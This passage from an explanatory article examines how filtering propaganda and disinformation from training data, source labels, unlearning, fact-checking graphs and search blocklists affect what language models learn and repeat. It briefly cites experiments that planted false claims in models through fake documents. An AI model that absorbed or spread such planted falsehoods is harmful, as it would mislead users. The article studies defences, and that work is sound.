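The model could learn that a claim is likely to appear after a propaganda site's label and unlikely to appear after an election office's. When the model is in use, the developer would put a reliable source's label before every answer. The model would still have learned the content of the propaganda, which would help it answer questions about propaganda.

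The closest measurements concern insults and hate speech. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods that label training text as toxic or non-toxic and then ask the model for non-toxic text. On one benchmark, the average toxicity of the output, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 41 to 22 with one method and to 19 with the other. On a second benchmark, it fell only from 31 to 28 and 30, respectively.

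Labels may work less well for false claims, since the tag that Slocum and colleagues put on their fake documents didn't stop the models from asserting the claims when the tag was absent. Labels might work better if the training data often showed a propaganda site contradicting reliable ones, which never happened in that experiment. Labels also have the same weakness as a site list, because a copied article gets the label of the site that copied it.

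### Evidence that filtering changes what a model knows

The best experiment on filtering out a particular kind of knowledge is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to produce models that lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with the relevant text and some without it. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8.4% of the main corpus. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage of training and put some of them back. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

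The filtered models scored about as badly as chance on questions about the removed subject when they weren't shown a list of possible answers. Their scores on other subjects did not noticeably fall. When the researchers trained them on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, they learned it much more slowly than models whose knowledge had only been suppressed after pretraining. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid that suppression.

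This shows that removing text can remove knowledge, and the effect can outlast later training. But O'Brien and colleagues could delete a whole subject, including true statements, and they deliberately removed too much rather than too little. Someone filtering election disinformation has to remove false pages about voting and keep the true ones. A model trained on no text about voting by phone might not learn the hoax, but it would be no better able to answer "How do I vote by text?", and it could still invent a service called "Vote by Text".

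When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it as well as the others did. A chatbot trained on data with no false narratives could therefore still repeat one from a web page it retrieved.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for knowledge than for general tendencies. A specific fact appears in few documents, so removing those documents can keep a model from learning it, but a model can be rude or compliant without having learned any specific fact. If they are right, filtering should work better against a detailed fabrication, such as a named laboratory or an invented quotation, than against a generally favourable attitude to a government. A model needs no specific knowledge to answer "yes" to a question about voting by text message, so that answer may be harder to prevent.

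### When bad text helps

Li, Chen and colleagues argue that removing unpleasant text from training data can make a model harder to correct. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They used the same amount of clean text for every model.

Without intervention, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan posts in their training data rose. But they also became better at recognising toxic text, and methods for reducing toxicity worked better on them. One method, steering, shifts the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it generates text. Another trains the model to prefer some answers over others.

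| Treatment | Toxicity with no 4chan posts | Toxicity with 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The benefit peaked when around 10% of the training data came from 4chan and shrank with more. Strong steering made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, while weak steering had little effect on this. With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan data still produced less toxic output than the clean model did with strong steering.

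The explanation is that a model with enough examples of toxic language represents it as a distinct feature, which developers can suppress without disturbing much else. A model may not represent disinformation this way. Insults look different from polite text, but "You can vote by text in California" looks like "You can vote by post in California". A model can learn which is true only from other text about the voting rules. The text containing false claims that is most worth keeping is therefore probably text that also refutes them, and a careless filter would delete it.

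Neither experiment used political disinformation. *TildeOpen LLM* filtered out pages from real disinformation campaigns but had no unfiltered model for comparison, and the experiments with planted falsehoods mostly measured the effect of adding text. It is reasonable to infer from these related results that filtering out propaganda helps, but no published study seems to have tested this by training the same model with and without a real campaign's pages and comparing the answers.

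### Remedies after pretraining

DFRLab overstates the case when it writes that a full retrain is the only fix once harmful text is in a model's weights, although the alternatives are imperfect. Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, tried to remove two political narratives from four finished models with about 12 to 14 billion parameters. One was that NATO's expansion forced Russia to invade Ukraine, and the other was that the United States is exploiting Taiwan and will abandon it. They collected each model's own answers that treated the narrative as credible, then trained the model to make those answers less likely.

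They saved each model at intervals during this training. The early versions had hardly changed. Many of the late ones repeated the narrative less often mainly because their answers had become repetitive, garbled or empty. To find a useful point in between, the researchers scored each version by

$$\frac{B-A}{B}\,(1-g)^2$$

where $B$ and $A$ are the numbers of answers that repeat the narrative before and after the training, and $g$ is the share of answers that have become degraded. (The score is zero if $A$ exceeds $B$.) Suppose a model repeats the narrative in 100 of 150 answers. A version that does so in 30 and garbles 15 scores $0.7 \times 0.9^2 = 0.57$. A version that does so in only 5 but garbles 75 scores $0.95 \times 0.5^2 = 0.24$.

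Selected versions repeated the narratives less often, sometimes even when the question attributed the narrative to commentators or compared it with another explanation. But some link remained, since models could still supply the real names when the researchers described the situation abstractly, with countries called A, B and C. The training examples also came from leading prompts, such as a request to explain why NATO's expansion had forced Russia to invade, so the method may partly have taught the models not to accept that premise.

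Another option is to check the model's answers without changing the model. Alber and colleagues built a checker for medical text using a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Their software breaks an answer into statements of the form "X treats Y" and looks for each one in the graph. If any statement is missing, it flags the whole answer. The software caught 91.9% of harmful passages with an F1 score of 85.7%, which implies about one flag in five was a false alarm.

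Voting rules would suit this method well. A database could list every way to return a ballot in each state, so the false claim that California accepts votes by text would match nothing in it. Someone would have to update the database whenever a court or legislature changed a rule, or it would flag correct answers. The method would be much less useful for checking a claim that an army captured a village yesterday, since true reports would be missing from the database too.

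For chatbots that search the web, a developer can exclude hostile sites from the results. This is the quickest remedy because it needs no training. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to avoid, those sites appeared in the search results for 1 of 34 answers, down from 30 of 34. But 10 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show any effect. The same stories may have reached Claude through sites that weren't on the list.

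### Who decides what counts as disinformation

*TildeOpen LLM* describes its site list as a legal obligation, "not a research decision or an editorial choice", because the EU prohibits distributing the sanctioned outlets' content. It is not as clear that training a model on an article counts as distributing it. The topic filter for Russian text was clearly the developer's own choice. The paper justifies that filter on the grounds that censorship had already distorted the text, so leaving it unfiltered would have let the Russian state decide what the model learned.

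Gururangan and colleagues argue more broadly that every corpus reflects someone's judgement about which text is worth keeping. Their rebuilt GPT-3 filter gave higher scores to school newspapers from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas, although nobody had intended that. A developer who refuses to judge whether sources are truthful still has a filter, which may favour well-written disinformation over accurate text that is poorly written.

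Critics of such filtering can point out that the categories are unstable. When State Media Monitor reclassified Voice of America's parent agency, a filter based on its ratings would have started deleting millions of pages it had previously kept. The 20 narratives in *SWARM* include the claims that the United States seeks global dominance and that Western media censor important information. Many people with no connection to Russia believe one or both. The coders disagreed about 24% of the pages on media censorship, but only 5% of those on whether Ukraine's army has a Nazi ideology.

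A government could also use the same tools to suppress the truth. The Russian law that *TildeOpen LLM* cites as a reason for filtering formally bans "false information" about the armed forces. A Russian developer who followed it would remove accurate reports of the war and could call the result a corpus free of disinformation. People using the model couldn't see what was missing, and those who wrote the deleted pages would have no way to appeal.

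The case for filtering is strongest when public records can settle whether a claim is false, as state law can for claims that people may vote by text message. It also requires the developer to remove only particular false claims and keep text that discusses them. The case is much weaker for broad narratives that mix facts with opinions. Publishing the list of blocked sites and the criteria for removal would at least let outsiders find mistakes.

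Few developers publish details of how they filter their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked the results. Penedo and colleagues write that companies often treat such choices as trade secrets. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a commercial model rejects a known hoax because its developer filtered the hoax out, because the model learned from fact-checks, or because post-training taught it the right answer.
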